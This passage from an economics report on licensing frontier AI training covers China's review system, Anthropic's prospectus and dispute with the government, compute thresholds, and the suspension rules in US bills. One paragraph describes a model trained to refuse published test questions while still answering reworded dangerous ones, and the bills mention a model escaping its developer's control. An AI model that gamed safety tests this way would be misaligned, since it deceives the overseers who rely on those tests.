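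The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, doesn't seem to publish how long the review takes. Baidu offered its Ernie chatbot to invited users in March 2023 and could open it to everyone on 31 August, about five and a half months later, though part of that wait came before the rules existed. In 2024 an employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the Financial Times (*China deploys censors to create socialist AI*) that the company's model had failed at first for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers what to change and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

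Companies also got clearer instructions as the system developed. Under a technical standard of February 2024, they were supposed to test a model on at least 2,000 questions. The model was supposed to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set it ought to answer. Officials could still ask their own questions, so passing the published tests didn't guarantee approval.

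The number of approvals has grown quickly. Companies registered 238 generative AI services with the national regulator in 2024 and 446 in 2025, bringing the total to 748. The review hasn't prevented a large industry from developing, but these figures are much weaker evidence about lost projects, because the published lists leave out companies that failed, gave up or never applied. Many of the listed services are also narrow products that cost far less to develop than the largest models.

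The system may have discouraged some companies from training their own models, because a company that builds its product on a model that has already passed review can usually complete a simpler local registration instead. Companies had registered 435 products this way by the end of 2025. Building on somebody else's model is also much cheaper, so it is hard to tell how many companies chose it because of the review.

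Politics can also make the review harder to plan for. Apple needed a Chinese partner to offer its AI features in China and chose Alibaba. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that their application had stalled at the regulator during the trade dispute between China and the United States. The delay reduced the value of an existing Apple product in one market, but a company that trained models mainly for China would have more to lose.

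### What Anthropic told investors about government action

In its prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, Anthropic describes several ways the government could damage its business. According to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company mentions the June restriction and warns that similar actions could happen again. It also describes an earlier dispute, in which the president ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department later designated the company a risk to its supply chain.

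*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. A federal district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The uncertainty had lasted more than seven months when the prospectus became public.

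Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. The larger worry is commercial customers, who might delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts however the courts rule, as the company warned in its prospectus, according to Nolan. The company also expects that its views on AI safety could attract "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Published requirements would make it harder for officials to single out one company in this way.

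*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) also describes warnings that future rules could restrict where Anthropic deploys its models and which customers it serves. Tighter regulation in the United States and other Western countries could help competitors in places with fewer rules.

Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they usually list far more dangers than they expect to face. These warnings concern revenue, customers and reputation rather than plans for training. Still, a developer that might lose the right to sell a finished model has less reason to train it. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop, and there is a 10 percent chance that officials will permanently withdraw it soon after release. If the model would otherwise be worth $2 billion, that risk reduces the expected profit from $1 billion to $800 million. If it would be worth $1.2 billion, the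 expected profit falls from $200 million to $80 million, a reduction of 60 percent.

### How investors reacted

Economists often measure the effect of a government decision with an event study, which compares a company's share price with what it would probably have done on an ordinary day. The abnormal return is

abnormal return = *R* − (*a* + *b* × *M*)

where *R* is the share's return over the event, *M* is the market's return, and *a* and *b* come from how the share and the market moved together in the past. If investors hadn't expected the decision and nothing else happened, the abnormal return estimates how much it changed the company's value.

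Nvidia's shares fell about 6.9 percent on 16 April 2025, the day after it disclosed the H20 licence requirement, while the Nasdaq index fell about 3.1 percent. If Nvidia normally moved in line with the index, the fall beyond the market's effect was 3.8 percentage points, or roughly $100 billion of market value. If it normally moved twice as much as the index, that figure was 0.7 points, or about $20 billion. Even this range is uncertain, because tariff worries were also affecting chip companies that day and the index itself includes Nvidia.

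Studying many decisions together reduces such problems. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani and colleagues examined what happened to American suppliers when the United States restricted exports to their Chinese customers. The suppliers' shares had an average abnormal return of about −2.5 percent, a total loss of some $130 billion in market value. Their bank borrowing, profits and employment also fell relative to other companies. This is reasonably good evidence that export controls hurt sellers, but most of the sellers weren't AI companies, and the study measures the effects of losing customers rather than of needing a license to train a model.

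Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT is closer to the June restriction. At the end of March, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues compared Italian companies whose work was more suited to the technology with those whose work was less suited to it. During the ban, shares in the more suited group returned about 9 percent less. That seems very large for the temporary loss of a service that was only four months old. The two groups were also in different industries, so their returns may have differed that month for other reasons.

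*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, found a much briefer effect on programmers. Output by Italian users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered as people found ways around it. Both studies measure harm to users, and neither shows whether OpenAI changed its investment.

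For venture funding, the closest evidence comes from European privacy law. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared funding for European and American start-ups before and after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018 (*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, 2021). Funding for European start-ups fell relative to funding for American ones, especially among young companies. This fits the pattern in medical devices, where small firms responded most to regulation. Unlike discretionary licensing, though, the privacy rules applied to everyone and didn't require permission to start. Investors may also have moved money from Europe to the United States, which would make the gap between the two larger than the fall in Europe.

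Nobody could do a normal event study of the June restriction because Anthropic's shares weren't yet on a stock exchange. Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* reports the fall in a contract that let traders bet on the company's value. A 3.7 percent drop from the May valuation would be about $36 billion. But only about $8.6 million of these contracts were open, so a few traders could have moved the price.

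The other large American developers were poor subjects too. OpenAI was private, and Google, Microsoft and Meta earn so much from other businesses that news about AI licensing might not noticeably move their share prices. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers can measure the effect of the next decision more directly, though only a large effect would stand out. If a share normally moves about 3 percent a day for reasons unrelated to the market, its abnormal return would have to be about 6 percent before researchers could be fairly confident that the decision had caused it.

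## Would developers abandon a run, shrink it or move it?

A developer that couldn't get a licence for a training run would usually have a better option than abandoning it. The best option depends mainly on how far the developer's ideal run exceeds the compute threshold. If the run is only slightly too large, the developer can shrink it and lose little profit. If it is a hundred times too large, shrinking it would destroy most of the profit, so the developer has more reason to keep applying for a licence or to train abroad. Total spending on AI might hardly change in the short term, even if developers trained far fewer of the largest models in the United States.

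### Comparing the alternatives

Take again the project that costs $1 billion and is worth $2 billion. Suppose its cost is proportional to compute and its value rises with the square root of compute, so a run a quarter of the size produces a model worth half as much. The $1 billion run is then the most profitable size. If it is *m* times the threshold, shrinking it to the threshold loses this share of the profit:

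(1 − 1/√*m*)²

The table uses invented figures to compare shrinking the run with applying for a license or moving abroad. It assumes that a developer that applies has a 70 percent chance of approval, loses a tenth of its profit by waiting, and does the smaller run if officials refuse. Moving abroad is assumed to raise the cost by 20 percent. The table leaves out the cost of applying.

| Ideal run as a multiple of the threshold | Shrink at once | Apply and wait | Move abroad and keep all customers |
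|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $914 million | $877 million | $800 million |
| 4 | $750 million | $833 million | $800 million |
| 10 | $532 million | $774 million | $800 million |
| 100 | $190 million | $681 million | $800 million |

In this example, the developer should shrink its run if the ideal size is less than about 2.5 times the threshold, apply for a license if it is between 2.5 and 6.5 times, and move abroad if it is larger. But if moving reduced its revenue by a tenth, the profit from moving would drop to $600 million and applying would be better in every row.

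Delay causes most of the shrinking. Even if approval were certain, a wait that cost a tenth of the profit would make developers shrink any run planned at up to about 2.1 times the threshold.

The square root is only a guess. If customers paid mainly for the best model available, a quarter-size run might produce a model worth $500 million instead of $1 billion, and the profit from shrinking the run would be $250 million instead of $750 million.

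A developer could also join a company that already has a licence, contributing researchers and data in return for a share of the profit. For the largest run in the table, the developer would need to keep at least 68 percent of the profit to do better than applying alone. A licensed partner would know that the developer had few alternatives and could probably demand more than the remaining 32 percent. Inflection, a start-up that had trained a model with about 10^25 operations, made a rather similar deal without any licensing law. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and agreed to pay the start-up about $650 million, mostly to license its models.

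A company could also keep investing in AI without needing a licence by turning to fields where models take less compute to train. When Epoch AI searched in mid-2025 for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, it identified none that generated images or audio, and none in biology or game-playing.

### French firms with 49 employees

Firms cluster just below a threshold because those that would otherwise be slightly above it lose little by staying small. The best-known evidence comes from France, where firms with 50 or more employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and report more to the government.

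Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms' tax records from 1995 to 2007. Far more firms had 49 employees than 50, and unusually few had between 50 and about 59. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12 percent were the same size the next year, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47 and 2 percent of firms with 52. Firms just below the 50-employee limit were also unusually productive for their size, which suggests that some would have grown without it.

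The paper estimates that the rules were as costly to firms as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. It puts the loss to the whole economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Much of the 3.4 percent comes from unemployment, so that figure has no close parallel in AI.

Some of the clustering came from firms under-reporting their staff. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted staff from payroll records instead of the firms' own tax declarations, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared too few employees jumped from about 50 to 70 percent at the threshold. Garicano and colleagues also tried payroll data and got similar cost estimates, because their method relies mainly on the shortage of larger firms rather than on the spike. The rules probably did keep some firms smaller,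 but the tax data exaggerate how many stopped at 49.

An AI regulator that relied on developers' own figures could have the same difficulty telling smaller runs from inaccurate reports. It could check those figures against other evidence. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes ways to estimate training compute from either the hardware used or the number of parameters.

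### Is there clustering near 10^25 or 10^26?

If developers were avoiding a threshold of 10^25 operations, there should be many runs just below it and few just above it. In the example, that gap would extend up to about 2.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10^25, with numerical estimates for 25. Thirteen of those 25 are in the range that should be nearly empty, including six at or below 1.2 × 10^25.

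Developers had little reason to avoid 10^25 when they trained these models. The EU's duties for models above it began to apply only in August 2025 and don't include a licence. The list also omits models below the threshold, so it can't show whether an unusually large number fell just under it. Epoch AI identified another 22 models that were probably below 10^25 but might have been above it.

There is even less sign of developers keeping runs just below 10^26, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. Only two models on the list have estimates above it, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 and Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. The highest estimate below it is 6.4 × 10^25, for GPT-4.5, so no estimate is just below the threshold. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* also shows the largest run in Epoch AI's database growing exponentially up to August 2026.

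The data are too imprecise to rule out narrow clustering. When Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's test scores, it is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, a model listed at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP could have used anything from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A spike as narrow as the French one would not show up in these data. Neither threshold required permission to train, so developers might respond much more strongly to one that did.

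### How well smaller runs and post-training replace scale

The DeepMind formula used earlier for halted runs suggests that shrinking a run raises prediction error (loss) only slightly. If a developer cuts a run from 3.6 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 operations and chooses the best mix of parameters and data for each size, the predicted loss rises from about 1.82 to 1.85. Small differences in loss can matter a lot to customers, though.

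The loss from a smaller run can also be measured as a delay. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A developer limited to a quarter of the compute it wanted would then be about 16 months behind. If a model's value falls by 25 percent a year, the developer loses about 32 percent of the value, somewhat less than the half assumed in the example. If the value halves every year, it loses about 60 percent.

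Small runs may improve more slowly than this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past gain came from methods that help most at large scale.

Post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after its main run, can add a lot of capability at low cost. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that turning its V3 model into R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on some mathematics tests, cost about $294,000. V3 cost about $6 million and used roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, well below 10^25. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, because it put more effort into post-training.

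Developers still pay for larger runs, so they don't treat these methods as a full replacement. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs after GPT-5. Post-training can also become a large run itself. In July 2025 xAI said it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the model's initial training.

The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) warns that compute may become a poor guide to risk as developers improve fine-tuning, specialised small models and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. But distillation is a limited substitute for large training runs, because someone has to train the larger model first. If a licensing law stopped new large models, developers could still distil existing ones, but the gains would eventually run out.

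A law can also restrict post-training as an alternative. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set compute thresholds. One would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23. Another would regulate post-training as well as total compute. Under such rules, a developer refused a license would have fewer ways to improve its existing models and more reason to turn to other products or countries.

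If post-training stayed legal, licensing could greatly reduce frontier training without much effect on total investment. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. It had divided its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and serving users, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Suppose the largest runs take 15 percent of the budget, or $7.5 billion, and officials refuse them all. If OpenAI found other uses, including inference, for four-fifths of that capacity, its compute spending would fall by $1.5 billion, or 3 percent. The fall would probably grow if OpenAI's older models began to lose customers.

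Joining a licensed company would also keep most of the money in AI, but it might not reduce frontier training at all. Moving abroad would leave worldwide investment and frontier training nearly unchanged but would reduce both in the United States.

### Training in another country

Moving a training run abroad avoids licensing only if the law doesn't cover training abroad. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) discusses governments that oversee AI trained in their territory or by companies headquartered there. If a law covered American companies wherever they trained, a developer would also have to move its headquarters, and perhaps its ownership, abroad to avoid licensing.

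A developer that moved a run abroad would also need chips there. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's known large AI clusters, and China about 15 percent. Many other countries need American export licences for advanced chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to let G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, 35,000 of them could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 33 days, but one of 10^27 would take 11 months. A foreign cluster of that size could handle a run near the thresholds in most current proposals, but not the largest runs.

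The US government could also refuse to export chips for runs it had refused to license at home. Under Belfield's broader proposal, countries could import advanced chips only if they had approved AI regulation of their own, so developers would have few places to move a run.

The supply of power would also limit moves abroad. OpenAI's computing capacity used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Moving a quarter of it would take nearly 500 megawatts, which few foreign sites could supply at short notice. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, so they wouldn't have to build a data center, but they would need a cloud company with spare capacity in the right country. They would also still owe money under many existing contracts.

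Staff are probably less of an obstacle, because engineers can supervise a distant cluster without moving. But if the law covered the work of people in the United States, an engineer who helped with an unlicensed run might risk prison or a ban from the industry under the Sanders–Casar bill's penalties.

Access to American customers is likely to matter most to a decision to move. The developer in the example would make $800 million by moving, but it would lose $200 million if the move also halved its revenue. The Sanders–Casar bill would require approval before release, so a developer that trained abroad could still be unable to sell its model in the United States. BASF could move its plant science headquarters to North Carolina because it sold few modified crops in the market it was leaving, but an American AI developer that moved would risk losing one of its most important markets.

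Developers would have the most reason to move a run abroad if the law set a low licensing threshold, applied only to training in the United States, and let companies import the finished model. Even then, they would need the US government to keep allowing chip exports.

### Established companies and newcomers

Critics of licensing say it protects large companies, which can bear long delays that would bankrupt a newcomer. Supporters reply that only the largest companies train models big enough to need a licence. Belfield makes this argument, estimating that regulators could concentrate on 5 to 10 companies and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what development costs.

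The threshold determines how many companies need a licence. At the chip speed used in the first section, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $21 million at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $210 million. Many start-ups could afford the smaller run. The models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, including Inflection and the French start-up Mistral as well as Google and Meta.

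A fixed threshold also covers more companies over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, though its low and high scenarios for 2027 were about 10 and 80. In the median projection, only 11 models released in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Most models that needed a licence would then be well behind the frontier. Belfield's claim is therefore reasonable only if officials keep raising the threshold, as he expects.

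The claim that licensing protects incumbents is stronger when their competitors have to cross the threshold. In *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, Gourio and Roys treat the French rules as a one-time cost when a firm first reaches 50 employees plus a continuing payroll tax. A training licence might have a similar cost structure. Suppose the first application costs $100 million, mostly for security and new staff, and each later one costs $20 million. A company that trains six large models pays an average of about $33 million per model, while a newcomer with one model pays $100 million. The established company can also sell its existing models while it waits for a licence. The device studies described earlier found the same disadvantage for small firms.

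Companies that stay below the threshold could gain. Garicano and colleagues estimate that if wages were fully flexible, the French rules would raise small firms' profits by about 7 percent, because large firms would hire less and wages would fall. If licensing led the largest AI developers to buy fewer chips or hire fewer researchers, smaller companies could get them more cheaply. They might also win customers from a large developer whose next model was late.

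So a licence would protect incumbents from newcomers that wanted to train equally large models, but hurt them in competition with companies that trained smaller ones. Newcomers just below the threshold would have a reason to stay there, like the French firms with 49 employees. The largest companies could then have fewer direct rivals, even while they paid most of the cost of the licensing system.

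### A model of whether developers comply

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, use game theory to study a related decision, how open a developer makes a general model it has already built, from 0 (completely closed) to 1 (completely open). A regulator sets a minimum openness θ and a penalty *p* for any model below it. A second company then pays to adapt the model, and the two companies share the revenue.

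If the penalty is too small, the developer keeps its model closed and pays. It prefers this to meeting the threshold when

*p* < θ × (δ*a*₁ + *a*₀ − ε*a*₁ − *ca*₁)

Here *a*₀ is the original model's performance and *a*₁ is its performance after the second company has improved it. δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε measures how much openness benefits the developer's reputation, and *c* is the cost of running the model. The right-hand side is what the developer would lose by opening its model just enough to comply. A more capable model usually earns more when closed, so a larger penalty is needed to make its developer comply.

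When the penalty is large enough, the developer often chooses exactly the threshold, θ, the same clustering seen in France. If both the threshold and the penalty are too high, it doesn't release the model at all. For some weak models, regulation can make both companies better off, because a more open model encourages the second company to improve it.

In the model, a rich developer may treat the penalty as a business expense instead of complying or withdrawing. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set a fine of at least $1 million a day, or at least $365 million a year, which a developer with a very profitable AI model might accept.

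The model leaves out most of what would make a training licence different. The developer has already paid for its AI system, so the model can't predict whether the developer would have started the project under a licence requirement. The penalty is certain, so there is no approval risk and nothing to gain by waiting for a decision. The developer also has no competitors, although Qiu and colleagues suggest that real companies might comply because they expect their rivals to. A model of training licences would need to let several developers choose the size and location of their runs before they knew whether officials would approve them.

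## Which features of a licence would change developers' decisions most?

The timing of the licensing decision probably matters most, followed by limits on revoking a licence, because a developer has far more to lose after training than before it. Clear criteria and quick decisions also help, especially when a developer has already invested heavily. Some of these features would also make it harder for officials to stop a dangerous model.

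### An early decision compared with a late one

Suppose a project costs $1 billion and officials refuse 30 percent of projects. Under one licence they decide on the training plan, and a refusal costs the developer $100 million because it can use most of its computing capacity elsewhere. Under another they decide on the finished model, and a refusal costs $600 million, even after allowing for what the developer can still do with the model. (All these figures are invented.) For a model worth $2 billion, the expected profits are

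early: 0.7 × $1,000 million − 0.3 × $100 million = $670 million

late: 0.7 × $1,000 million − 0.3 × $600 million = $520 million

The table also includes a less valuable model and a two-stage licence. Officials refuse 20 percent of plans at the first stage and 12.5 percent of finished models at the second, which again stops 30 percent of projects in total.

| Officials decide on | Expected profit, model worth $2 billion | Expected profit, model worth $1.2 billion | Lowest value at which the project is worthwhile |
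|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | $670 million | $110 million | $1.04 billion |
| The plan, then the model | $620 million | $60 million | $1.11 billion |
| The finished model | $520 million | −$40 million | $1.26 billion |

With the same chance of refusal, the late decision would end the less valuable project and the early one wouldn't. An early review may delay training, but for the $2 billion model it would still be better than an instant late decision unless the delay reduced profit by more than about 21 percent. If the model's value fell by 25 percent a year, it would take a delay of nearly five months to reduce profit by that much.

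But officials know more about a finished model than about a plan, so the two licences would stop different projects. Suppose 30 of every 100 models would be dangerous, and officials would refuse 15 dangerous projects and 15 safe ones if they judged only plans, but 27 dangerous and 3 safe ones if they judged finished models. Licensing finished models would cost developers an extra $15 billion (30 refusals at $500 million each) but keep another 12 dangerous models off the market. It would be worth the extra cost if the average dangerous model would do more than $1.25 billion of harm.

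A late licensing decision can't prevent harm that happens before release. A thief could copy the model during training, or the model could attack other computers while the developer was testing it. A two-stage licence would let officials check security before training and assess the model's abilities later.

### Three proposals that limit the government's power

The Great American AI Act draft, the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill from Anthropic would all let developers train without permission. They are still useful examples because a training licence would need similar rules about when officials may intervene and who can overrule them.

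The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists fines, court injunctions and licences for outside auditors, but no emergency power to halt a model. Labour unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Its most disputed part would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

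Its sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, then split the draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the safety rules went into H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. This bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. It is unclear whether a suspension order could stop a run that had not yet passed 10^26 operations, because the definition of a frontier model refers to one that "was trained" with more than that.

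Some supporters think the power would come too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weak safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. Trahan proposed such a power on 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Officials would probably intervene more often under her version, but developers could fix problems while doing so was still cheap. Her version would also preserve stronger state laws, which the July text would override in some areas. She had not released the full revised text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

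Anthropic's draft uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. No other federal agency could suspend one. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the risk would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state rules, a step most Democrats oppose.

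*What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International) reports two objections to the draft, that its thresholds are high and that Anthropic would to some extent be regulating itself, since it would have to follow the law it drafted. The draft would also make it harder for the government to repeat the June order against Anthropic's models. A company spokesperson said the draft matched Anthropic's earlier policy framework, but that framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), also offered lawmakers a broader option. Under that option, an agency could seek to block a company's further releases if an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, whether or not the harm was imminent.

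### Published criteria and early consultation

Published criteria help a developer most when they let it predict the decision. In the one-application model, a developer with a 70 percent chance of approval expects to make $630 million if it waits for the decision and the delay reduces its profit by a tenth. If it could tell from the criteria whether its plan would pass, it would commit immediately if so and spend nothing otherwise. Its expected profit would then be $700 million, making the criteria worth $70 million. They would be worth $180 million if a slower review reduced profit by 30 percent and 60 percent of early spending could not be recovered.

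The FRONTIER Act sets a clear threshold for coverage of 10^26 operations, which officials could raise but not lower. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. A company planning a run just below the threshold would be safe from the sudden change that the Sanders–Casar bill might allow. The disadvantage is that officials could not lower the threshold if dangerous models became cheaper to train. Anthropic's framework acknowledges this problem and suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on what models can do.

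The Act's safety standard is much vaguer. It requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and no developer could calculate either with much confidence. A more precise standard would need better tests. OpenAI's proposed federal rules depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). For now, promising clear criteria might only move the uncertainty from the licence decision to the choice of tests.

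Early consultation can help before good tests exist. If officials pointed out a weakness in a draft plan and the developer fixed it, the plan's chance of approval might rise from 70 to 80 percent. If delay would reduce profit by a tenth, the developer should then commit early when its sunk share is below 40 percent, rather than below about 23 percent. The advice has to be reliable, though. Anthropic worked with the government on Fable 5's safeguards before launch and still had to take the model off the market three days after launch.

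### Deadlines and renewal

A decision deadline reduces the cost of delay only if something happens when officials miss it. The FRONTIER Act's deadlines would have force because its provisional orders would expire. The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days after that to decide. Without that decision, the secretary couldn't issue a final order, so the provisional one would lapse.

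A final order would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only with a new written finding, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. Together, the first two orders could keep a model off the market for 135 days. If the model's value fell by 25 percent a year, it would lose about 10 percent in that time.

Short deadlines can lead to worse decisions. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. An AI regulator with too few experts might instead refuse whatever it couldn't finish checking in time.

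A developer must stop when its licence expires unless an official renews it, whereas an emergency order stops binding the developer when it expires unless an official extends it. How often a developer must renew its licence can greatly affect its value. Suppose a company would earn $1 billion a year indefinitely, which is worth $10 billion today at a discount rate of 10 percent. If it must renew its licence every year and officials refuse 10 percent of renewals, the company is worth only $5 billion. If it renews every ten years, as under Jayapal's charter framework, the same refusal rate leaves it worth about $9.4 billion.

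A licence for a single run would need to last only until training finished, plus some allowance for chips arriving late. Longer licences are more useful to companies, because their data centres and contracts outlast any one run. But a longer licence also protects a company whose safety work has got worse, unless officials can revoke it.

### Revocation and the courts

A narrow power to revoke lowers the chance that a developer loses its model after paying for it. The scope of a revocation also matters, because it determines how much of its investment the developer can recover. Unless the secretary chose otherwise, a FRONTIER Act order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its output. If the order also banned internal use, the developer would lose nearly everything it had spent on the run. The secretary could instead restrict only certain users or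 uses, which would cost the developer much less.

The Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule might not prevent another order like the one in June, because it covers only actions taken wholly or substantially on that ground. Officials might still use export controls for another national security reason.

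An appeal is worth much less if it is slow. If a finished model was worth $2 billion and lost 25 percent of its value each year, it would be worth about $1.73 billion if a court restored it after six months, but only about $840 million after three years. If officials had instead refused the developer's training plan, winning after three years would be useless, because the model would cost $1 billion to train, more than it would then be worth.

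The two bills differ on whether a model stays in use during a court case and which side has to persuade the judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model would stay suspended while the developer challenged the order. Except on constitutional grounds, the developer couldn't go to court until the secretary had issued a final order. The court could then overturn the order only if it was unlawful or unreasonable, a difficult test to meet. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay in use while the government tried to persuade a judge. That would protect the developer from a mistaken shutdown, but would leave everyone else exposed if the model was dangerous.

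This difference may already be holding up legislation in the Senate. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays a report that a bipartisan bill stalled partly because Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power of injunction. Anthropic has said that an early court decision in its dispute with the Pentagon, which paused its designation as a supply-chain risk, gave its business partners more certainty, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

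Anthropic's June framework also describes a compromise in which an agency could act at once when a catastrophe was imminent, but its order would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The model would temporarily lose value in order to protect the public, but the developer would know roughly how large that loss could be.

### Reusing earlier approvals

A developer that trains several similar models could save a lot of time if officials reused results from earlier reviews. Suppose the first review takes six months and reuse cuts each later one to two months. For a $2 billion model that loses 25 percent of its value a year, the shorter review would save about $174 million. The developer would save about $870 million over five such models.

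Officials could safely reuse some approvals but not others. The security of a data center may hardly change between two runs, so checking it twice would achieve little. A test showing that one model can't help design a biological weapon is much weaker evidence that a larger model can't. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to define which changes to a model count as "substantial", so developers would know in advance which upgrades needed a new risk assessment.

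Letting developers reuse earlier approvals would favour established companies, because newcomers have none. Officials could reduce this advantage by publishing security plans they had accepted, with sensitive details removed, for other applicants to copy.

### Why officials might need discretion

It is hard to write rules for dangers nobody has seen yet. A law written around biological weapons and cyberattacks might leave officials unable to stop a model that was dangerous in some other way. Anthropic's draft has this weakness because it lists the risks that can justify a suspension.

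Companies can also learn to pass fixed tests without making their products safer. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when they detected an official test, as American regulators revealed in 2015. An AI developer could train a model that refuses the published test questions but still answers dangerous ones phrased differently. Officials can make this harder by keeping some tests secret, but applicants will then be less able to predict the result.

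Society may also gain by waiting before it risks irreversible harm. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that people should be more reluctant to build on wild land if they can't restore it afterwards and will learn more later about its value, even if they don't dislike risk.

The same reasoning applies to an AI model. Suppose releasing it would bring society $1 billion in benefits in the first year. After that, there is a 90 percent chance of another $10 billion in benefits and a 10 percent chance of $50 billion in irreversible harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of $5 billion ($1 billion + $9 billion − $5 billion). If officials can learn within a year whether the model is safe, and release it only if it is, waiting has an expected value of $9 billion.

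Bernanke's rule applies here too, but the mistake to avoid is society's rather than the firm's. A delay helps only if officials learn something during it that they couldn't learn more cheaply after release. If they learned nothing in this example, the year's delay would cost $1 billion and leave them facing the same gamble. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance if people die whom the model would have helped doctors save.

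### What discretion can cost

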